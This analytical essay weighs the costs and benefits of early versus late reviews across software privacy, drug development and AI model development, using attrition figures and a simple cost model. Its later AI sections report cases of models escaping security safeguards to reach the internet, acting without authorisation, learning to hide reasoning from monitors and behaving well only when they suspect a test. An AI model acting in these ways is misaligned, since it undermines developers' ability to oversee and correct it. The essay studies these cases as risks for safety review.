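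The EDPB therefore leaves some room for later repair of mistakes made at the data stage. But that room may be small in practice, and the EDPB lists more possible safeguards for development than for deployment. Before training, a developer can leave out especially sensitive websites, respect sites that refuse automated collection, or replace real names with invented ones. It can also wait between collecting the data and using it, to give people time to object. Once the model is in use, the options are mainly to filter its answers and try to suppress what it has memorised.

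The EDPB's opinion guides regulators case by case, and a developer can't learn from it in advance whether they would find a particular model lawful. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, EU data protection authorities consider this amendment unnecessary because the opinion already confirms that companies can do so.

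### How early privacy reviews work in practice

Privacy by design depends on engineers, and many of them have a narrow idea of privacy. Hadar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy by designers*, interviewed 27 software developers and found that they mostly thought of privacy as data security, meaning keeping outsiders away from the data. Developers who think this way could easily miss harm from their own company's use of the data, which was the problem at Everalbum. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, interviewed six senior engineers and found little sense of responsibility for privacy or control over it, and frustration at dealing with lawyers. These are small studies of attitudes, and they don't measure whether the resulting products were worse.

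A written assessment can also miss the main risk if it starts from a wrong assumption. South Wales Police prepared one for its use of live face recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the assessment inadequate because the police had assumed that scanning people's faces did not infringe their right to privacy.

Facebook, now Meta, has reviewed products for privacy on an unusually large scale. In 2019 it agreed to a $5 billion settlement over charges that it had misled users about their control over their data. According to the FTC, the settlement requires the company to review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy before implementing it, and to document its decisions. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) also requires it to record any safeguards it knew about but rejected, and why, which makes the review harder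 to treat as a formality. But two of the five commissioners dissented, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* notes their doubts that the order would effectively constrain Facebook.

Meta now reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. Twice a year, its product teams spend six to eight weeks planning privacy work. Meta turns many legal duties into standard internal requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time, so that teams can consider them at the start of a project. Senior experts handle new kinds of product that the requirements don't cover, including some AI features, and turn their decisions into further requirements.

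Reviewing a plan doesn't catch mistakes in carrying it out. In 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order, partly because of failures in Messenger Kids, an app that was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* describes coding errors in 2018 and 2019 that let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved. In the text chats, the app didn't check whether the contacts a child selected were all approved to talk to each other. A reviewer who saw only the app's design would probably have approved it. The errors began before the 2020 order, so they aren't evidence that its reviews failed. Meta contests the FTC's proposal, and in November 2026 its lawyer argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight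 Of FTC Settlement*.

Meta has since handed much of the reviewing to AI. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve updates before they reached Meta's billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms before launch that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

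Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. The internal documents, however, showed that it was considering automation for riskier subjects too, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

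Meta's new system moves review earlier. Writing for Meta, Protti (2026) explains in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the system scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. This could well catch routine mistakes sooner than an overworked human reviewer would, but it may be worse at noticing a harm that no existing requirement covers, and it leaves fewer people in a position to object. Protti gives no figures for how many risks the AI misses or how often the experts overrule it, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta's earlier reviews are also better.

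## What does drug development show about stopping failures early?

Drug companies know far more than software or privacy teams about how often early checks turn out to be right. Most of the drugs they test fail, and researchers have counts of those failures going back to the 1960s. The companies also have a strong reason to drop failing drugs early, because the last trials before approval cost the most.

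### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug development usually starts with a target, typically a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Researchers screen large collections of molecules for any that act on the target, then modify the best. They test the resulting candidate in cells and animals to see whether it works there, whether it is poisonous, and what dose people might tolerate.

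Before a company can give the candidate to anyone in the United States, it must send these results and a plan for the first human trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it does not object, the company may start the trial, provided an ethics committee has also approved it.

Phase I usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works. The company and the FDA then normally hold an end-of-Phase II meeting to discuss whether the results justify a large Phase III trial and what that trial should measure. The FDA mostly gives advice at this meeting, but companies have good reason to listen, since a trial that measures the wrong thing may be useless for approval.

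Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug, and this time it can't proceed until the FDA approves. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can ask for new warnings or withdraw its approval.

The FDA can also stop a human trial with a "clinical hold" whenever it thinks the participants face an unreasonable risk. Drug regulators therefore review the same drug repeatedly instead of picking one stage, and they ask for more evidence as more people are about to take it. It can be reasonable to test a drug on thirty volunteers under medical supervision before there is enough evidence to sell it to millions.

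### How many drugs fail, and what the failures cost

In drug development, "attrition" means the share of candidates that fail at each step. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures for 9,704 development programmes between 2011 and 2020. Of the programmes that entered Phase I, 52% got through it, compared with 28.9% for Phase II and 57.8% for Phase III. The FDA approved 90.6% of those that applied. Multiplying these rates gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 programmes that reached human trials.

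Eighteen large companies tested 2,092 active ingredients in people between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 first approvals. The average success rate per company was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. This is not directly comparable with a lower estimate that covers programmes at 1,779 companies, many of them small. Most other estimates are near 10%. Phase II has the lowest pass rate in nearly all of the studies that Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) reviewed in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, probably because it is the first test of whether the drug helps patients.

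Estimates of the cost per approved drug vary even more. Tufts CSDD (2014), a research centre that studies drug development, put the average at $2.558 billion, including failures and the cost of tying up money for years. The full study, published by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues in 2016, used confidential data from large companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts, which were available for only a minority of recent drugs, and got a median of roughly $1 billion. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion in research spending per new drug at leading companies. None of these estimates is reliable on its own, but they all include a great deal of money spent on drugs that never reached a patient outside a trial.

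The standard argument for finding failures sooner comes from Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). They combined data from 13 large companies with Lilly's own to calculate how many candidates a company needs at each step to get one approved drug. The costs below are in millions of dollars and leave out the cost of capital.

| Step | Share that pass | Candidates entering per approval | Cost per candidate | Cost per approval |
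|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 51% | 24.3 | 9 | 219 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 69% | 12.4 | 5 | 62 |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | 15 | 128 |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | 40 | 185 |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | 150 | 235 |
| Application for approval | 91% | 1.1 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 4.1% | | | 873 |

A drug that never failed at any step would cost about $264 million, so failures account for roughly 70% of Paul's total before the cost of capital. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, puts the share at about 75%. Adding the cost of capital brings Paul's total to about $1.8 billion.

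Testing a candidate in Phase III costs ten times as much as testing it in Phase I. Paul and colleagues therefore wanted companies to run small, cheap trials early to find out whether a drug has a useful effect before committing to large ones. Fewer candidates would then enter Phases II and III, and a larger share of them would succeed. Companies could spend the savings on finding better candidates.

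The table also shows how much this could save. Suppose a new test, used just before Phase II, catches half of the candidates that would have failed there. About half of the remaining candidates would then pass Phase II, instead of a third, and the company would save about $61 million per approved drug. If the test costs $5 million per candidate, the net saving is $38 million per approved drug, or about 4% of the total cost.

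Now suppose Phase II success rises to 50% because the company picked better targets. It then needs about a third fewer candidates at every step through Phase II and saves about $190 million. Although the Phase II success rate is the same in both cases, choosing better candidates saves several times as much as stopping bad ones a step sooner.

The test also has to avoid rejecting good drugs. If it wrongly rejects one in ten of them, the company must start with 11% more candidates to get the same number of approvals, which turns the $38 million saving into a loss of about $17 million. For reviews in general, the trade-off depends on a few more quantities, but a modest error rate can eliminate the benefit of checking early.

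### Two companies that tried it

AstraZeneca is the best-known example of a company that changed how it chose drugs. Between 2005 and 2010 its productivity was below the industry average because, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), it got more compounds than average into late trials, where they failed at a higher rate. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the company's review of its projects from those years, which led to a checklist called the "5R framework". Before a project moves forward, its team must show that it has the right target, the right tissue (the drug reaches the part of the body where it needs to act), the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential.

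AstraZeneca reported that the share of its drug candidates that made it from selection, before human trials, to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company also published its failures, but it had no control group of projects run the old way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new approach.

Some of AstraZeneca's rise would probably have happened anyway. A company that starts from an unusually bad period tends to do better in the next one, even if it changes nothing. The whole industry was also improving. One of the studies in Kimmitt and Vieira's review found that success from Phase I to launch rose from 7.5% in 2008–2011 to 11.6% in 2012–2014, and *The endless frontier?* (2020) reports that attrition fell significantly in most phases after 2010. But that industry-wide rise of about half is much smaller than AstraZeneca's nearly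 fivefold rise, so it would be surprising if the reform had done nothing.

BioCentury raises a different doubt, which is that the results cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. Checklists of this sort are easier to fill in when scientists already understand the biology. Schuhmacher and colleagues also put AstraZeneca's success rate from Phase I to approval at 13.2% for 2006 to 2022, slightly below the average for large companies. That period includes some of the bad years, so the 13.2% rate doesn't contradict AstraZeneca's figures, but it makes them look less exceptional.

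Eli Lilly went further in 2001 by setting up Chorus, a small unit that only does early tests and hands over any drug that passes. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes a staff of 24 who hire outside experts and laboratories for most of the work. The staff look for the cheapest experiment that would change the odds of a launch, in either direction. None of them follows a drug into the later stages, so they have little to gain from continuing work on a weak one.

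One of their cases was a psychosis drug, called X32 in the article. Three years into development, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the brain. The team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on for two more years. Chorus then took over and showed within seven months that the drug had no benefit.

Chorus also rescued 4AB, a candidate drug for neurological disorders that Lilly had abandoned before any human trial because similar molecules affected people's vision. In several small trials, Chorus found no vision problems and some sign of benefit. By 2008 the drug was in late Phase II.

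By the end of 2007, Chorus had finished work on seven molecules and recommended four for full development and three for termination. It worked at almost twice the usual speed and for less than a third of the usual cost. But seven molecules is a very small sample, and Lilly's managers didn't choose them at random. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes the unit as still operating independently within Lilly after ten years, which at least suggests that the company found it worth keeping.

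Even when a separate early stage works, it delays successful drugs if the company waits for Chorus's verdict before working out how to manufacture them in bulk. Harvard Business Review therefore recommends the approach only where most projects fail and late work costs 5 to 50 times as much per project as early work. It predicts that a separate early stage would mostly just delay software and consumer products, which usually work in the end. Frontier models resemble drugs in that late work costs far more than early work, but developers have so far released most of the models they planned.

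### How good does the early test have to be?

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) raises the most important objection to testing early and often, which is that drug companies did far more early testing and it didn't help. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, chemists became able to make hundreds of times more molecules per year, and the cost of screening them fell about tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and candidates became more likely to fail in human trials than in the 1970s.

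Their explanation is predictive validity, which is how well the result of an early test agrees with the outcome that matters later. They measure it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the early test ranks candidates exactly as the later outcome would. A correlation of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, so a company that tests a million molecules and picks the highest scorer has still picked at random.

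In their simplest model, each candidate has an early score *Y* and a true quality *R*, both normally distributed. The company advances candidates that score at least *y*, and a candidate is good if its quality is at least *r*. The share of advanced candidates that are good is then

P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, the correlation is 0.5, and the company advances only the best-scoring candidate out of every 10,000. The formula gives a success rate of about 34%. If the company tests ten times as many molecules and advances the best in 100,000, the rate rises to about 46%. If it still picks from 10,000 but improves the correlation to 0.6, the rate rises to about 52%. Most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold increase in testing as a triumph, but would have trouble detecting a 0.1 change in correlation.

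A better correlation doesn't always help more than extra testing. If the company had been advancing the best candidate in every 100, the success rate would have started at about 13%. Ten times more testing would have raised it to about 23%, while the better correlation would have raised it to 19%. Scannell and Bosley claim only that the small improvement in validity raises the success rate more across much of the range they studied. Unfortunately, people are most tempted to do more testing when the test is poor, which is when more testing helps least.

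Adding further tests doesn't solve the problem either. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good and only those scoring in the top tenth on every test are kept, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome finds about 70 of the good ones. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 find about 30, and three with correlations of 0.6 find about 14, because each extra test throws out more good candidates. The single strong test also lets through a smaller share of bad ones. A second test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and barely predicts the final outcome.

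Many early tests in medicine appear to be weak. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies confirmed the main findings of only six. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites research in which only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised human trials, and finds no evidence that animal results for stroke carry over to patients.

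Scannell and Bosley suspect that medicine uses up its best tests, because when an animal or laboratory model predicts human results well, researchers soon find a good treatment and stop needing the model. They are left with the diseases whose models predict badly. This hypothesis is hard to check, because nobody can give thousands of rejected molecules to people to see which rejections were mistakes. It fits the history, though, since many of the great drug discoveries of the mid-twentieth century came from trying a small number of substances directly on patients. This method was slow, often badly designed and sometimes dangerous, but it tested something very close to the outcome that mattered.

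Researchers can use genetics to get early human evidence without giving anyone a drug. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active, much as a drug might. If those people get a disease less often, a drug that acts on the same protein has a better chance of working. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from human trials to approval as those without it. The advantage grows with researchers' confidence that they have identified the right gene, but hardly depends on how strongly the variant affects the disease.

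Other work supports this. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that approval was more than twice as likely when the causal gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support. Most of this research is retrospective, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that it doesn't show how much a company would gain by choosing genetically supported targets from now on. King and colleagues did find that the link held in later results for single-gene disorders.

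Even with genetic support, most drugs fail. If 8% of drugs without such support succeed, then about 21% of those with it do. A company would be wise to use genetic evidence when choosing what to work on, but it would still need to run Phase II.

AI developers have the same problem with early tests, and it is worse in one way because a model at an early checkpoint still has months of training ahead, while a drug in Phase I is already the molecule that pharmacies would eventually sell. Developers can also run thousands of automated tests cheaply, much like the drug industry's mass screening. If those tests poorly predict what the finished model does in real use, running ten times as many may add little. A few slower tests, such as having biologists try to get real help from the model, could be more useful.

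### Good drugs dropped and harms found late

Any early review can pass a bad project or stop a good one, and people notice the first mistake much more than the second. A bad drug that gets through eventually fails in a large trial or harms patients. When a company drops a good drug, nobody tests it again, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Lilly's 4AB is an unusual case because someone went back to it. Harvard Business Review notes that the antidepressant Prozac, later one of the industry's biggest sellers, also narrowly escaped cancellation.

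A company can roughly count the failures it avoided but not the dropped drugs that would have succeeded, so early rejections look more accurate than they are. Some scientists think the rejected drugs hold a lot of value. Petsko (2010), a biochemist, tells drug companies "I REALLY want your Phase II failures" in *When failure should be the option*, an essay on the shortage of new medicines.

A company that stops more drugs early also needs more drugs to start with. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* points out that moving effort from Phase III to early human trials requires many new candidates, each with a reasonable chance of success. Without them, a strict early review mostly leaves the company with nothing to develop.

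Vioxx is the best-known example of the opposite mistake. Merck began selling this painkiller in 1999, after it passed every stage of FDA review. In 2000, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and kept selling Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo. Around 20 million Americans had taken it by then. In 2005, FDA safety researcher David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

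A stricter review before sale might not have caught this. In the bowel trial, the difference became clear only after about 18 months of use, longer than most people had taken the drug in earlier trials. Heart attacks are also common enough that a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Very rare side effects are even harder to detect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

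But the first warning came four years before the withdrawal, so late discovery was only part of the problem. Merck had a plausible innocent explanation and a lot of revenue at stake, and the FDA had little power to make the company run the trial that would have settled the question. The FDA could withdraw its approval, but that was a drastic step when the evidence was disputed. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies and new warnings for drugs already on sale.

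## When does an earlier review pay for itself?

Whether an early review saves money depends on how often it is right, what its mistakes cost, and how much more a late fix would cost. A small calculation with hypothetical figures shows how these factors combine.

### Two chances to find a flaw

A company is developing a product that may have one serious flaw. The chance that it has the flaw is *p* = 0.2, and the loss if every review misses the flaw is *L* = 200. All costs are in millions of dollars. The company can review the product early, late, or at both stages.

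| Symbol | Meaning | Early review | Late review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | Chance that the review catches the flaw, if there is one | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| *f* | Chance of a false alarm, if there is no flaw | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| *F* | Cost of fixing a flaw caught at this review | 1 | 20 |
| *W* | Cost of a false alarm, such as needless work or delay | 1 | 10 |

Assume that the two reviews make their mistakes independently and that every fix works. Leave out the cost of running the reviews. With a single review, the expected cost is then

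*p*[*dF* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)*fW*.

The first part covers products with the flaw, which the company either fixes or misses, and the second covers false alarms about sound products. The early review alone gives 0.2 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 200) + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 24.24. The late review alone gives 0.2 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200) + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 8.0. A company that could afford only one review should therefore choose the late one. Its fixes cost 20 times as much, but it misses only 10% of flaws, compared with 60% for the early review, and each missed flaw costs $200 million.

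With both reviews, the early one catches 40% of the flaws. The rest go on to the late review and cost an average of $38 million each (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200). The total cost, in millions of dollars, is 0.2 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 38) + 0.16 + 0.4 = 5.2. The last two figures are the cost of false alarms from each review. Adding the early review saves $2.8 million, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that to run.

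More generally, if *C* is the expected cost of a flaw that reaches the late review, and the other symbols stand for the early review, the early review pays (before its running costs) when

*pd*(*C* − *F*) > (1 − *p*)*fW*.

In the example, the early review catches a flaw in 8% of projects and saves 37 each time, an average of 2.96 per project. Its false alarms reduce this by 0.16. Slightly more than half of the 2.96 comes from catching flaws that the late review would have missed, and the rest comes from cheaper fixes. Arguments for earlier review usually mention only the cheaper fixes.

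*A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) presents a fuller version for software, with any number of checks in sequence. It includes the cost of setting up each check, lets the chance of missing a flaw fall as reviewers put in more effort, and allows one mistake in the requirements to cause several in the code. Wagner varied the inputs for a small program to see which ones changed the return on investment most. The kind of document that contained the flaw accounted for 47% of the variation by itself, and the order of the checks for less than 1%. In a simplified version limited to coding flaws, the order mattered much more in combination with other factors, which Wagner found surprising. This is weak evidence about timing either way, because the first analysis included some nonsensical sequences, such as system testing before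 anyone had inspected the requirements, and left out the harm done by failures for lack of data.

### How the answer changes with the numbers

False alarms are the easiest way to lose the benefit of an early review. In the example, sound products outnumber flawed ones four to one, so the early review produces two false alarms for every flaw it catches. Each catch saves 37, so the company would do better without the early review if a false alarm costs more than 18.5. Two false alarms per catch isn't unusually bad. In *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) reports that an average of 66% of the warnings from three tools that scan Java code were false, with a range from 31% to 96%.

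Rare flaws make false alarms a bigger problem. If only one product in 100 has the flaw, there are about 50 false alarms for each catch, and the early review loses money even at $1 million per false alarm. A large enough *L* can reverse this. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies an old statistical result that the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. It notes that the same detector should therefore become more "paranoid" as the stakes rise. Reviewers checking whether a model helps with biological weapons should accept many more false alarms than reviewers checking for rude answers.

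The value of an early review also depends on how steeply fix costs rise, though less than one might expect. Wagner's survey of 68 papers found that removing a defect took about 1 staff-hour in a requirements review, 8 in system testing and 27 once customers had the software. That is a steeper rise than Menzies and colleagues found on their 171 projects. Wagner gave large and small studies equal weight and had to drop two extreme values to get the 27-hour figure, so these numbers are rules of thumb. If a late fix in the example cost 2 instead of 20, the early review would still be worth 1.5, almost entirely because it gives the company a second chance to catch the flaw.

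The benefit also depends on the review's predictive validity. An early review that caught 10% of flaws instead of 40%, with as many false alarms, would be worth only 0.6 and could easily cost more than that to run. If each false alarm also cost $10 million, the company would lose money on the review.

So far we have assumed that the flaw does no damage before the late review. If an uncaught flaw does $50 million of harm before then, the value of the early review rises from 2.8 to 6.8, because the late review can't recover that loss, however accurate it is.

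Sometimes the company can skip the early test and apply the cheap fix to every product, as Android's engineers did when they changed programming languages. If the fix costs $1 million per product and always works, the expected total cost is $1.4 million, compared with $5.2 million for the two reviews. Applying the fix to every product remains the better choice as long as it costs less than $4.8 million per product. The company doesn't have to predict which products need the fix, but it must be right that the fix works.

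### Software, personal data, drugs and AI

The earlier fields meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Software | Personal data | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fix | Often 1.5 to 3 times the early cost, but much more for some design choices | Anything from a clearer notice to deleting a trained model | Companies can rarely repair a molecule, so they abandon it after paying for the trials | Anything from a new filter to repeating pre-training |
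| Early check | Finds many flaws, but few that appear only when the program runs | Shows what data a project will use, but not what a model will memorise | Often predicts results in patients poorly | Useful for training data and familiar dangers, weak for abilities that develop later |
| False alarm | Some of a developer's time | Less data to use, or months of waiting | A good drug that patients never get | Anything from an hour's checking to a delayed training run |
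| Harm before the last gate | Usually little | Possible as soon as a company collects the data | Possible, but only among supervised volunteers | Possible through theft, leaks, misuse by staff or the model's own actions |

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can often repair a product that fails a test. The entries for AI also vary much more from flaw to flaw than those for drugs, so a company may need an early review for one danger but not another.

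### What a late fix costs in AI

If a model gives rude or careless answers, developers can add a filter or do more post-training. Either change may cost about the same a month before release as a week before, so saving money on fixes is a poor reason to review for these problems earlier. Dangerous knowledge from pre-training is different, because removing it reliably may require repeating the pre-training run.

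Repeating a final training run costs a company only a fraction of what it originally spent developing the model, because it already knows what it learned from the experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share spent on final runs was also low at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%).

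That fraction is still large. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to show that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. If the late fix in the example cost 100 instead of 20, the early review would be worth 8.6 instead of 2.8.

A company facing that bill would probably try a patch first. If a late patch costs $5 million but fails 30% of the time, each flaw that reaches the late review costs $78.5 million on average, and the early review is worth about $6.0 million. Early review can therefore be worthwhile even when a late fix is cheap, if that fix is unreliable. This assumes that the early fix works better than the late one, which is still uncertain for data filtering.

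Some mistakes in post-training are much easier to fix when caught early. While training several Claude models, Anthropic accidentally gave the software that scored their work access to their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Training on this reasoning may teach a model to hide its intentions there, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and had earlier affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

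Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that noticing the problem in those earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and a fairly reliable check on future training a couple of person-weeks. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the scoring software received. If 8% of samples were faulty, there would be a more than 99.9% chance that the 100 included at least one. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected one.

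The check took little effort, but it isn't clear how much harm it would have prevented. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. If such an error did weaken later monitoring, early review would be more valuable. In the example, if the flaw also lowered the late review's chance of catching it from 90% to 70%, the early review's value would roughly double, to 5.7.

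### Abilities that appear late

An early test can't find an ability that the model doesn't have yet. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A test halfway through pre-training would probably have missed this.

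Late tests can also use better evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested candidate models on a random sample of real user traffic to predict how often they would misbehave after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For smaller changes, assuming that the old model's rates would continue was often more accurate. The method requires a model close to the one the company plans to release, so reviewers can't use it at the planning stage.

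Better late tests reduce the need for early ones. If the late review in the example caught 99% of flaws instead of 90%, the early review would be worth 1.5 instead of 2.8. But a release review can't prevent harm that happens before release. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. For this kind of danger, even the "late" review has to happen before the company runs the model with access to company systems.

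### Delay and competition

The main harm from a false alarm at an AI company is lost time. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. If a false alarm left just 1% of this capacity idle for six weeks, it would waste about $45 million. The waste would be smaller if the company could use the chips for customers or other research, which is easier to arrange when reviewers raise the alarm before a run has started. A six-week delay, early or late in development, can also push back the release by six weeks, which may cost more than the idle chips.

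In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will eventually cost, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks.

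Caution can also benefit a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices attract good recruits, and that rivals copy those practices when they start losing candidates. Amodei admits that commercial competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

A company will tend to undervalue early review, because it pays for all of its delays but not for all the harm its model does to other people. If the company in the example bore only $50 million of the $200 million loss, early review would be worth $1.6 million to it instead of $2.8 million. The review would lose money if false alarms cost more than $11 million each, instead of $18.5 million. Liability and regulation can narrow this gap by making the company bear more of the loss.

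A delay hurts each company less if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own, as Nolan reports. A fixed wait delays sound models as well as flawed ones, even when a review raises no false alarm, but it gives reviewers time to work without first having to justify a delay.

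In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that delays of this length are enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If that is right, a company can't solve the problem by changing the date of its own review, though an earlier review could still catch particular flaws sooner.

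### When both reviews miss the same flaw

The example assumes that the two reviews err independently, so a flaw escapes both 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for people working with AI. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI assistant finds 70%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%.

If the early review catches only flaws that the late one would have caught anyway, the company still gets cheaper fixes, but 10% of flaws escape instead of 6%. The early review is then worth 1.4, about half as much as before. If late fixes are also cheap, at $2 million each, the early review loses money. Such overlap may be common in software, where an early scan and a later test sometimes look for the same errors.

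AI safety checks seem likely to overlap partly in what they miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports using several safety techniques because no single one is reliable enough, but raises the question of how far they fail for the same reasons. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) compared automated checks on what AI agents do and found that different checks miss the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. An earlier study of defences against harmful requests found the same pattern, but most of the overlap disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that some attacks are hard for every defence to catch.

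The overlap could be worse if the model recognises tests. OpenAI has published an example in which a model given an impossible coding task considered whether there might be hidden tests of its work. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both the early and late reviews, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that a simple statistical model, in which a large enough test can make the remaining harm as small as one likes, no longer holds if the AI can cause harm in ways that bypass detection.

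A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so an early review is more useful if it examines something other than the model's answers to test questions. Reviewers can check how the reward is calculated, look at who has access to the weights, or read the training data, which stays the same either way.

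## At which stages do AI companies and laws now require review?

As of December 2026, the rules on reviewing AI models are strictest just before public release. Some also apply when a company starts using a model internally, and a few apply during training. Hardly any apply when a company plans a model or chooses its data. Most of these rules are policies that companies wrote themselves and can change, but California can fine large developers that break the safety frameworks they publish under its law.

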